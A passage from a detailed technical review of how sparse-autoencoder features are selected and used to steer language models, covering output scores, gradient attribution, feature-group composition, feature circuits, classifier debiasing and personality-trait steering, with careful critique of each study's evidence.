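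Conversely, a feature can be useful for steering even if it doesn't distinguish one category from the other. Morise used a simplified, first-order version of DESSIRT to make Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. This version ranks features by how strongly a small push is predicted to shift the firing probabilities from the harmful collection towards the harmless one. Many of the top-ranked features fired about equally often in both collections. Of the ten most influential, four related to dangerous content or to refusing and complying, while the other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Steering with these ten features raised the average harmlessness grade from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5, and this version had the highest overall safety score of the methods compared.

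The controls used to test whether CorrSteer's feature selection matters are hard to interpret. Steering with the selected features raised accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%. With the same number of randomly chosen features per layer, accuracy was 6.3%, and with features selected after shuffling the labels, it was 6.2%. Cho and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, but guessing among four options would yield 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers in both controls. The controls show that not just any features would have helped, but they don't show how the selected features compare with others that leave the output usable.

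Cho and colleagues also tested their candidate features by intervention. In Llama 3.1 8B, they started with the best-correlated feature from each of 31 layers and kept only those that improved on the unsteered model. Of the 31 features, 27 passed on HarmBench, 24 on MMLU, and only 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The 26 that failed on MMLU-Pro had been more active when the model answered correctly, but amplifying them did not lead to more correct answers.

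## Can features be chosen by what they do to the output?

A feature's encoder weights determine where it fires, but the effect of turning it up depends on its decoder direction and on how the later layers respond. An SAE's training does not force this effect to match the inputs the feature fires on.

Even a perfect SAE would contain many features that activate on one thing and promote another, because a language model reads one token in order to predict the next. For example, a feature that activates on the word "primary" should make "school" more likely, since "school" often follows it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that activates on words for cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". They had an AI agent describe features of Gemma 2 2B twice, once by the texts that activate them and once by the tokens they promote. Among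 the features for which both descriptions passed their tests, 70.7% had descriptions that differed in meaning. That figure includes pairs with a recognisable link, such as cats and cuteness.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately. Both of their scores rely on a shortcut called the logit lens. The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a number, its logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. One can apply the same step to a feature's decoder direction:

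logits of feature i = Uᵀ · LN(dᵢ)

LN is the model's final normalisation. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form the feature's token list, which is a rough guess at what the feature promotes.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and note the token on which it peaks in each:

S_in = share of the peak tokens that are also on the feature's token list

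For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without steering. The steered run raises the feature by ten times the largest activation that any feature has at that point. In each run they take the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With p as its probability, r as its rank and |V| as the size of the vocabulary, the score is

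P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by less than half a percent. In practice the output score is the rise in the probability of one listed token.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has several spellings of "primary" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering did not make the word appear in the text, and strong steering produced "school" repeated many times, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength turned a sentence beginning "She saw" into one about a girl whose hair was a mess.

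The two features are typical of their layers. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reverses. In between, both are low. Only a few features score high on both, and steering with them has odd effects. One feature, whose list starts with "contact", made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

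The low scores in the middle layers may be partly due to the scoring method. A feature for refusing requests, or for a formal style, could change a whole answer without promoting any particular set of 20 tokens, so its output score would be low.

### How much does the filter gain?

Dropping features with low output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is somewhat circular, since the output score already measures whether steering makes those same tokens more likely. A better test is AxBench, a public benchmark in which a language model grades each steered answer from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that fails completely on one of them scores zero. These are the results for Gemma 2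 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered, new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores first published with AxBench, but the filter raised the score by only 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. AxBench also assigns each concept only one feature, so when the filter rejects a feature, it removes that concept from the average instead of finding a better feature. The scores for LoRA and prompting, however, cover all the concepts.

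Other results with the output score are mixed. Jørgensen and Hansen combined a low output-score threshold of 0.001 with their labels from Stack Exchange and tuned the strength for each feature. This brought SAE steering close to LoRA on AxBench, but not to prompting. They also found that features matched to labels by activation alone were surprisingly good at producing the labelled concept, so activation-based selection may work better than is usually thought when the labels are good. Liu and colleagues report that their agent selected better features for steering on AxBench than the output-score filter did.

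A feature's steerability may also be predictable without running the model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) argues that it can be predicted from where the feature's decoder direction lies relative to the others in the dictionary, because steering along one direction always affects other features too.

### Are interpretable dictionaries better for steering?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe when a feature fires and then use the description to guess which of 14 new passages would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench grades. They averaged each score over 100 features per SAE, ranked the SAEs on each score, and compared the two rankings with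 Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of SAE pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among those with 520 or 820 active features, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. However, Jørgensen and Hansen managed to steer with both sparse and dense SAEs from Gemma Scope.

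Wang and colleagues then tried to find each SAE's best features for steering. Their rule needs no token list. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token:

Cₖ = −(1/k) · Σ log pⱼ, summed over the k most likely tokens

ΔCₖ = Cₖ(steered) − Cₖ(unsteered)

Despite the name "token confidence", a low C means that the model is confident. With k = 1, which worked best, C is just the negative logarithm of the top token's probability. If steering raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, C falls from 0.69 to 0.11 and ΔC is −0.59. If steering lowers it to 0.1, ΔC is +1.61. The researchers ranked features by the size of the change in either direction, divided them into tiers, and kept the tier that steered best for each SAE. These are the resulting AxBench scores:

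| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new rule beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure of 52.52% is larger because it averages the percentage-point differences between the two methods' gains over no selection. Some of the advantage may also come from choosing the best tier by its steering results. ΔC doesn't depend on the intended concept, so a feature that made the model certain to output a comma would rank high, and only the later grading would show that it doesn't produce the concept.

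After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the interpretability score is still an average over the whole SAE. SAEs whose features are more interpretable on average don't have better top features for steering, but those top features could themselves be easy or hard to interpret.

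### Estimating the effect of every feature at once

The output score and ΔC both require running the model again for each feature. With 131,072 features and many prompts, this takes a lot of compute. Gradient attribution replaces these runs with an estimate.

One first chooses a number F to explain, such as the probability of a certain answer, and runs the model on a prompt. A backward pass, the same calculation that computes weight updates in training, then gives the gradient g. This is a vector as long as the residual stream, and each of its entries is the rate at which F changes with one coordinate of h. For an intervention that changes h by a small vector Δ, the first-order estimate is

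F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ g · Δ

Adding a feature with strength a means Δ = a·d, so the estimated effect is a(g · d). Ablating it means Δ = −z·d, so the estimated effect is −z(g · d). If the intervention covers several tokens, the estimate is the sum of their contributions. The same g is used for every feature in the dictionary, so each further feature requires only one dot product.

The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how good the estimate is. Suppose the later layers turn h = (h₁, h₂) into a probability that the next word is "great":

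p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), with u = h₂ − h₁/2

Text A, with h = (4, 1), has u = −1 and p = 0.27. Text B, with h = (1, 3.5), has u = 3 and p = 0.95. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) · (−½, 1), which is about (−0.10, 0.20) for text A and (−0.02, 0.05) for text B.

| Intervention | Estimated change in p | Actual change in p |
|---|---|---|
| Text A: add 0.5 units of praise | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Text A: ablate food (z = 3.5) | +0.34 | +0.41 |
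| Text A: add 5 units of praise | +0.98 | +0.71 |
| Text B: ablate praise (z = 3) | −0.14 | −0.45 |

The first estimate is close. The third would put the probability at 1.25, because a straight line keeps rising where the real curve levels off. The last estimate understates the praise feature's effect. Text B is already on the flat part of the curve, so a small change to the feature barely changes p, but removing the feature takes p down the steep part. Gradient attribution can therefore underrate a feature that has already pushed p onto the flat part of the curve.

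### What discovery scores can't identify

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses these estimates to judge the activation-based scores. It first proves that recorded activations and outputs alone generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Two models can give the same output for every activation vector that ordinary prompts produce, so any statistic computed from those prompts, such as a correlation or a difference in means, will be the same for both. Yet the models can respond differently to a vector that no prompt produces, and steering usually creates such vectors. If the intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

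In their simplest example, two coordinates of h are always equal and the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate is then perfectly correlated with the output, and a regression would predict that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but raising it alone does not change the output.

How much this matters depends on how much of the space the prompts cover. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, nearly all of a typical steering direction lay outside the span of the observed differences. This was almost inevitable, because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose differences can span at most ten of the space's thousands of dimensions. A larger sample would cover more. More broadly, they argue that nobody has to infer the effect from such data when the model's weights are available, because the gradient gives the missing slope directly.

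Their main theorem splits the gap between the regression's prediction and the gradient estimate into three parts. The first arises when the response is curved, so that the trend across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. The second comes from things that tend to vary with the feature but that the intervention does not change, such as similar features or activity at other tokens. In the example of the two equal coordinates, this second part is the whole gap. The third arises when the size of the change differs between prompts, as it does in ablation, and the model is especially sensitive on the prompts where the feature fires most. The three parts add up exactly to the gap, and a researcher can calculate each with one backward pass per prompt.

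The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. For features selected by a statistical importance score, the gradient estimate of the effect was typically 3% to 5% of the regression's prediction. The real effects of small steering steps agreed almost perfectly with the gradient. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the regression did so in 17% to 35%.

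The regression's 35% is worse than random guessing, but the comparison is unfair because the regression used only the activations at the last token. It therefore predicted no change for features that had fired only earlier in the prompt, and a prediction of zero counted as wrong. Regressions that averaged over all tokens mostly fixed this problem but still overstated the effects.

In one of the researchers' examples, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by the importance score hardly changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first removal changed the activations four times as much. The gradient predicted both results closely, but the researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results.

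Guo and colleagues tested whether each method could identify the feature with the largest effect when steered by its own maximum activation. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 cases, the importance score in 3 and the regression in 1. The researchers also selected sets of up to ten features per task and ablated them on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in most combinations. The second result is direct evidence against using the difference in means, the simplest contrastive rule, to find influential features. In Gemma 2 2B, however, sets chosen by importance score had larger effects than those chosen by gradient.

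At five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum. For interventions that strong, one has to run the model to find the effect.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, found the same split in a larger comparison of ten models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They tested SAE features and also directions they built for concepts chosen in advance. One kind of direction was the contrastive vector of Panickssery and colleagues, which is the mean difference between activations. Another was the mean difference between gradients, such as the gradients for "she" and "he" as the next word.

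The researchers scored each direction on how well it detected its concept in text and how much it changed the probability of the corresponding word. The second score averages the rise in probability when they strengthened the concept and the fall when they weakened it, using only strengths that left the model's general language ability almost intact. Activation differences were best at detection. Differences between activation gradients changed the output about twice as much as activation differences did, provided the researchers chose a suitable layer for each concept. SAE features had the smallest average effect on the output.

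In one extreme case, the model reads a list such as "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =" and has to repeat the right value. In the five models for which Drechsel and Herbold list detailed scores, the SAE feature detected the right value perfectly. Steering with the feature changed the probability of that value by only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, compared with 10 to 46 points for the gradient direction.

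Timing explains part of the gap. Two texts that differ only in one word, "he" or "she", have identical activations until that word appears. Contrasting them therefore finds features that respond to the word after it appears, but steering has to act before the model writes it. When the researchers instead selected SAE features at the preceding token, the mean effect rose from 0.050 to 0.075, still well below that of the gradient methods. Most of the improvement came from a few models, and detection got worse in all ten models.

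Drechsel and Herbold also replaced the single SAE feature with a set of up to 128 features. Neither detection nor the effect on the output changed much. This counts against the idea that single features steer poorly only because the concept is spread over several. But they ranked the features by their activations and chose the size of each concept's set by how well it detected the concept. Sets chosen by their effect on the output might have done better.

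### One feature, many effects

An output score from a single neutral prompt is useful only if the feature does much the same thing elsewhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this with three kinds of SAE at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed in each. Treating each set of changes as a vector, they calculated the average cosine similarity between the contexts:

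C = mean of cos(Δₐ, Δ_b) over all pairs of contexts a and b

A value near 1 means that removing the feature always shifts the output in the same direction. Values near 0 are ambiguous, so the researchers also checked whether the vectors formed a few clusters, lay along one line with opposite signs, or stayed within a small number of dimensions.

The study covered two groups of features. "Value-like" features help the model recall which country a city is in. "Pointer-like" features are active in almost every example of a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had one consistent direction of effect, as did 3 of 239 pointer-like features. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like features, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

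These counts depend on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and more than half of the value-like features fitted none of their categories. The result for pointer-like features still makes sense, because a feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and "car" when it is "car". No fixed token list could describe such a feature, since its effect on the logits changes with the word even though its function stays the same.

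Such features still matter to the model's performance. In one task, the model had to find a pair of trigger words among distractors and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine pointer-like features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Selecting features by their output score on the prompt "In my experience," would probably discard these pointer-like features, because that prompt contains nothing to look up.

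### From control to explanation

If a researcher chooses features because they change the output, we should expect steering with them to change the output. Success on new prompts shows that the control generalises, which is useful in practice. But it is weaker evidence than it seems about how the model normally produces the behaviour, because the researcher has already selected features that change the output.

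A feature can get a high output score without the model using it. Suppose we added a large multiple of the unembedding matrix's row for "hair" to the residual stream near the end of the model. The probability of "hair" would rise sharply, and this vector would get an excellent output score, even though it didn't come from an SAE or from anything the model had computed. The layer-22 feature may be part of how Gemma 2 writes about hair, but we can't tell it apart from such a vector by its output score of 0.81.

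Ablation provides more relevant evidence, whether one measures its effect or estimates it from gradients. It changes only features active on the prompt and removes exactly what they contributed, so a clear effect shows that later layers respond to the feature at its ordinary strength. Guo and colleagues note that this still doesn't establish whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it or the only mechanism behind it. In their Turkish example, removing the 23rd-ranked feature made the right answer more likely, so the feature had been suppressing it. It is still unknown which features led the model to "Turkish".

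## What have feature combinations been used to show about models?

One way to explain how a model gets from "Turkey" to "Turkish" is to find some features that represent the country and others that represent the request for a language, then show that the answer depends on both. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) attempted this for ten countries and three kinds of fact in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Their results are probably the best evidence so far that a set of features can correspond to part of the model's own computation.

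### Groups of features that fire together

Deng and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three completed examples about other countries. In every layer, they kept the features that were among the five most active on at least one token. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. Then they dropped every feature that fires on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated the features that were still connected, directly or through others, as one group.

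For example, suppose a prompt has six tokens, and feature A has the activations 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 1. Feature B in the next layer has 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and 0, so its correlation with A is 0.99 and the method links them. Feature C has 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and 6, and its correlation with A is only 0.72, so the method doesn't link it to A. A link therefore means that two features rise and fall on the same tokens, not that one causes the other. High correlations between layers are easy to get, because what one layer adds to the residual stream usually persists, and the next layer's separately trained SAE may well have its own feature for it. A group that spans twenty layers could consist of twenty features that represent much the same thing.

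A single prompt yields many such groups. To find the important ones, Deng and colleagues ablated each group and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Two or three groups usually mattered far more than the rest. Feature labels were a poor guide to what these groups represented. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label mentioning Spain, and some groups for translation languages had labels about programming. They therefore picked the groups partly by hand, based on what the model predicted after each ablation.

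In the China example, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% without any intervention. Ablating the China group changed the top predictions to Madrid (39%), Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin, so the model was still naming capitals. When the capital group was ablated instead, the top predictions were "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", none of them above 12%.

For the steering tests, they switched to plain questions without examples. They asked for the capital of China, ablated the China group, and raised each feature in the Nigeria group by a tenth of its highest recorded activation. The model gave "Abuja" a probability of 87%. Replacing the capital group with the language group, while leaving the China group unchanged, produced "Mandarin" (35%) and "Chinese" (28%). Making both replacements produced "English", Nigeria's official language, with a probability of 75%.

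Deng and colleagues repeated this for every combination of countries and facts, and for two further tasks. One was translating 11 English words into Spanish, French or German. The other was transforming 8 verbs, for instance into the past tense or an antonym. The table gives the share of steered answers that were right for the new target:

| What they changed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
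|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (country, word or verb) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (fact, language or transformation) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

In the larger Gemma 2 9B, the rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

These rates somewhat overstate how well the steering works. The researchers tried 20 steering strengths for each task and reported the best result, without setting aside separate test questions. For changes of country, a strength of 0.10 gave a rate of 96%, but 0.20 gave only 54%. Their scoring also counts an answer as correct if a correct answer appears anywhere in its first five tokens. When they steered from China's language to Nigeria's capital, the most likely next token was "Lagos", at 73%, while "Abuja", the correct answer, was at 23%. The full answer named both cities.

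Moderate steering strengths were enough here, which is encouraging because Templeton and colleagues suspected that changing one feature at a time was why they had needed extreme values. But the Nigeria group has features in many layers, and their effects add up, so the total change is larger than "a tenth of the maximum" suggests.

### Groups compared with single features

For country facts, Deng and colleagues also tried only the most influential feature for each country and each relation, the one whose ablation changed the output most. This gave success rates of 83% for the country, 83% for the relation and 75% for both. The groups of features scored 13, 10 and 15 percentage points higher. They infer that the model represents a concept across a population of features.

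The comparison is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may still be true. One feature in one layer already produced most of the effect. The group also changes the activations more in total than the single feature does, and the researchers don't mention tuning the strength separately for single features. A fairer test would match the size of the two interventions, or compare the group with an equally large set of features chosen some other way.

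Their specificity tests are more informative because they show what ablating a group leaves intact. With country groups ablated, the model still correctly answered all the questions about other countries and facts, all the verb questions, and 93% of the translations. With translation groups ablated, it still scored 100% on country facts and verbs, but its accuracy on other translations fell to 83%. The researchers say they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's output and didn't add the error term back. Omitting that term had ruined the model's accuracy in the SpARE experiments, but judging by these scores, it did little harm here.

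The verb groups were much less specific. Ablating them cut accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions. Steering with them changed the transformation 81% of the time when the target was a word's first letter and 31% of the time for capitalisation, but never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. In most of these failures, the model produced unintelligible text.

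Some of the failures show what the groups contained. When Deng and colleagues steered towards the past tense of "sink", the model answered "sought" or "slid", as if the group stood for words beginning with s. Steering towards capitalisation produced "The Past Tense Of The Word", so that group seems to control a style of writing in capitals rather than an operation on one word. They think the zeros occur because countries and languages have a recognisable set of words to promote, whereas almost any word can be an antonym of something. A model would do better to compute the antonym from the given verb, perhaps in its attention heads. This fits what Hoang and colleagues found for pointer-like features, whose effect on the output depends on the rest of the prompt. Steering with groups like Deng's works well when the relation can be expressed by promoting a class of words, such as currencies or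 German vocabulary.

### How much does composition show?

Evidence from combining feature groups is harder to dismiss than evidence from a feature set that only makes one answer more likely, because an artificial vector like the one for "hair" in the previous section would also do that. The Nigeria group led to "Abuja" when the question was about a capital, and to "English" when the researchers also put in the language group. The same language group led to "Chinese" when the country was China. Ten country groups and three relation groups made 30 combinations, which produced the right answer most of the time. No group can simply contain the answer, because the answer changes with the other group.

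The two changes also hardly interfere with each other in this task. If they succeeded independently, both would work in 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of cases, and the observed rate was 90%. In translation, the expected rate was 74% but the observed rate was 64%, so the groups do interfere with each other there.

Part of this success comes from how the groups were selected. For country facts, Deng and colleagues picked the groups whose ablation changed one ingredient of the answer but not the other, so they were already selecting for composition. The result is not circular, though, because they selected groups by ablating them with one style of prompt and tested them by amplifying them with another.

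A more serious objection is that composition might only add the features' separate effects on the logits. Suppose the Nigeria group adds 4 to the logits of "Abuja", "naira" and "English", and the language group adds 4 to those of "English", "French" and "Polish". "English" then gains 8, and every other word on the two lists gains 4. If all the logits started equal, "English" would become e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as any of the others. The model would give the right combined answer without retrieving which language Nigerians speak.

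The locations of the groups count against the simplest version of this account. Eight of the ten country groups begin in the first layer, and the one for Nigeria is concentrated in the early and middle layers. The relation groups lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the model. Features in the earliest layers probably identify the country's name, and facts such as its capital have to come from later layers. If so, these later layers treat the injected "Nigeria" much as they would the word itself. One could test this by steering only the first few layers and checking whether the model still gives the right capital, currency and language. Deng and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each feature separately, layer by layer, but did not steer the early layers alone.

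Composition therefore supports the idea that the model represents country and relation as separate, reusable parts, at least for simple facts. It doesn't show that these groups of features are the main way the model answers ordinary questions. Removing the China features from a normal prompt is better evidence for that, because those features were already active. Even so, some of a concept usually remains after its group is removed. When the researchers replaced "fish" with "here" in a Spanish or German translation question, the model answered with the word for "sea".

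Finding what the residual stream contains is different from finding how the model computes it. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer does, while an SAE's features describe what is in the stream at that point. With transcoders, changing the language of a translation worked in only 27% of cases. On some prompts, the researchers could ablate nearly all of the most active transcoder features without changing the answer, and they suspect that much of the relevant information was in the error term. The experiment was small and required changes to the method, so it gives little reason to doubt the SAE results. But there is less support for the stronger claim that the groups are modules of the computation than for the claim that the stream carries country and relation separately.

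### Following a signal through the layers

The method described by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tackles the computation more directly. They look for the features that affect a particular choice and also estimate how those features affect one another. Their main example is subject-verb agreement, in which a model has to continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". They measure the choice with

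m = log P("are") − log P("is")

Each test compares two texts that differ only in the number of the subject. For a feature with activation z on the singular text and z′ on the plural one, they ask how m would change if they ran the model on the singular text but gave this feature its plural value:

effect = m(singular text, with z set to z′) − m(singular text)

The value z′ comes from a real sentence, so the feature stays within its natural range. The gradient method from the previous section can estimate this effect for all features at once. A single gradient can be inaccurate when the response is curved, so Marks and colleagues average the slope of m over ten points between z′ and z. In the earlier toy example, such an average predicts a fall of 0.48 when praise is removed from text B. The true fall is 0.45, and a single gradient predicts 0.14.

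A similar approximation estimates the strength of each link, which is how much of one feature's effect on m passes through a given later feature. Features and links above a threshold form the circuit. Marks and colleagues use SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and they include the error terms as separate nodes.

A circuit of this kind makes a claim that one can test, namely that the rest of the model hardly matters for the choice. To test it, the researchers set everything outside the circuit C to its average value and calculated

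faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the whole model, and m(∅) is the result when every node has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. On new sentences, a circuit of about 100 nodes reproduced more than half of the behaviour in the small model Pythia-70M, and about 500 nodes did so in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits made of neurons instead of features needed around 1,500 nodes to reach half in Pythia-70M and around 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuit removed the model's ability to choose the right verb.

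Two details make these figures less impressive. The researchers tested only the last two thirds of each circuit, because the early features respond to specific words that don't recur in the test sentences. Each error term also counts as a single node, although it is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. The circuits performed much worse without the residual stream's error terms.

Marks and colleagues studied how models make verbs agree with their subjects in sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", where another noun stands between the subject and its verb. They raised the threshold until the circuits were small enough to label by hand. In both models, some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verb forms. Others detected the start or end of a relative clause and helped carry the subject's number past the clause to the verb's position.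 Gemma also had features that tracked a noun's number throughout the phrase containing it.

This is a hypothesis about a mechanism, with an order of steps, which steering at one layer can't provide. Somebody who adds a "plural" feature at layer 12 learns that the later layers respond to it, but not where the signal comes from or what it passes through. However, the labelled circuits, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each had a faithfulness of 0.21, so they cover only about a fifth of the behaviour. The larger circuits that cover most of it are unlabelled. A later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), tests the agreement features more strictly.

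Marks and colleagues also ran their method without choosing a behaviour beforehand. They grouped similar predictions that Pythia-70M made on a large collection of text, and computed a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. Some predictions that looked like one behaviour involved two sets of features. In one cluster, the model continues a numbered sequence, such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3". Some features in its circuit promote the next item of any sequence, and others respond only to a repeated pattern and copy from its earlier occurrence. Steering the model to count upwards would not have revealed this difference. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these automatically discovered circuits as an open problem.

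### Removing gender from a classifier

If a circuit shows which features a model relies on, removing the undesirable ones should change how the model behaves on new data. Marks and colleagues tested this with short biographies of professors and nurses. They trained a classifier on a language model's activations, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could therefore fit the training data by learning either profession or gender.

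They then computed the classifier's circuit, looked at the texts on which each of its features fired, and ablated the features that a person judged to be irrelevant to the profession. This removed 55 of 67 features in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma 2 2B. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that ignored gender would predict it correctly 50% of the time:

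| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Chosen features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Chosen features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

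Although it was retrained on only the one-sided data, the corrected classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data. The random control is weak evidence, because most of the random features were probably inactive anyway. A better comparison used the balanced data to find the features most responsible for predicting gender. In Pythia, removing the same number of these gave the same accuracy on professions as removing the hand-picked features (88.5%), and in Gemma it gave slightly higher accuracy (80.8%). The people reading the features had therefore picked nearly the right ones without any balanced examples.

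So the classifier had relied on the removed features for gender, and their descriptions were good enough to act on. It is less clear whether the experiment also shows a need for SAEs. According to the blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, the task is too simple, because deleting words such as "she" and "he" works too. In the post's test on a different language model, a classifier trained on the one-sided data without gendered words reached 92.7% on balanced data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on balanced data. Features that merely detect individual words could therefore explain the result. But deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting a circuit might reveal a bias that nobody had thought of, although this experiment didn't test that.

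### Personality traits and step-by-step reasoning

Countries, plurals and gendered words are easy to spot in a text. Other researchers have used feature steering to make claims about models' broader dispositions. The two studies below both start from contrastive selection, but their final interventions often use a single feature.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features of the Big Five personality traits. They wrote 500 pairs of sentences per trait, such as two ways of behaving at a karaoke night, and kept features that fired on many more sentences of one kind than of the other. They then used each candidate feature to steer an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. A language model and psychologists judged whether the steered model's answers changed in the expected direction. The main tests used one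 feature per trait, at five times its maximum activation in either direction.

The table shows how often the model chose the answer typical of a trait on a personality questionnaire. The last column is for an ordinary contrastive vector at the same layer:

| Trait | No steering | Feature lowered / raised | Vector subtracted / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 71% | 63% / 78% | 42% / 81% |
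| Conscientiousness | 87% | 83% / 90% | 76% / 72% |
| Extraversion | 45% | 40% / 66% | 14% / 30% |
| Neuroticism | 21% | 10% / 44% | 13% / 93% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% / 54% | 35% / 61% |

The features moved every trait in the intended direction, though openness barely changed. At least 94% of the answers remained valid. The vector changed agreeableness and openness more than the features did, but it failed for conscientiousness and extraversion, which fell whether the researchers added or subtracted it. Its 93% for neuroticism means little because only 14% of those answers were valid.

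Zhang and colleagues also claim "functional faithfulness", meaning that changing one feature shifts many related behaviours coherently. They take this to suggest that the feature is integrated into the model's reasoning. As evidence, they report a test of social skills in which raising the extraversion feature improved expressive skill from 0.45 to 0.52 and lowered attention to detail from 0.50 to 0.41, much as one might expect from research on people.

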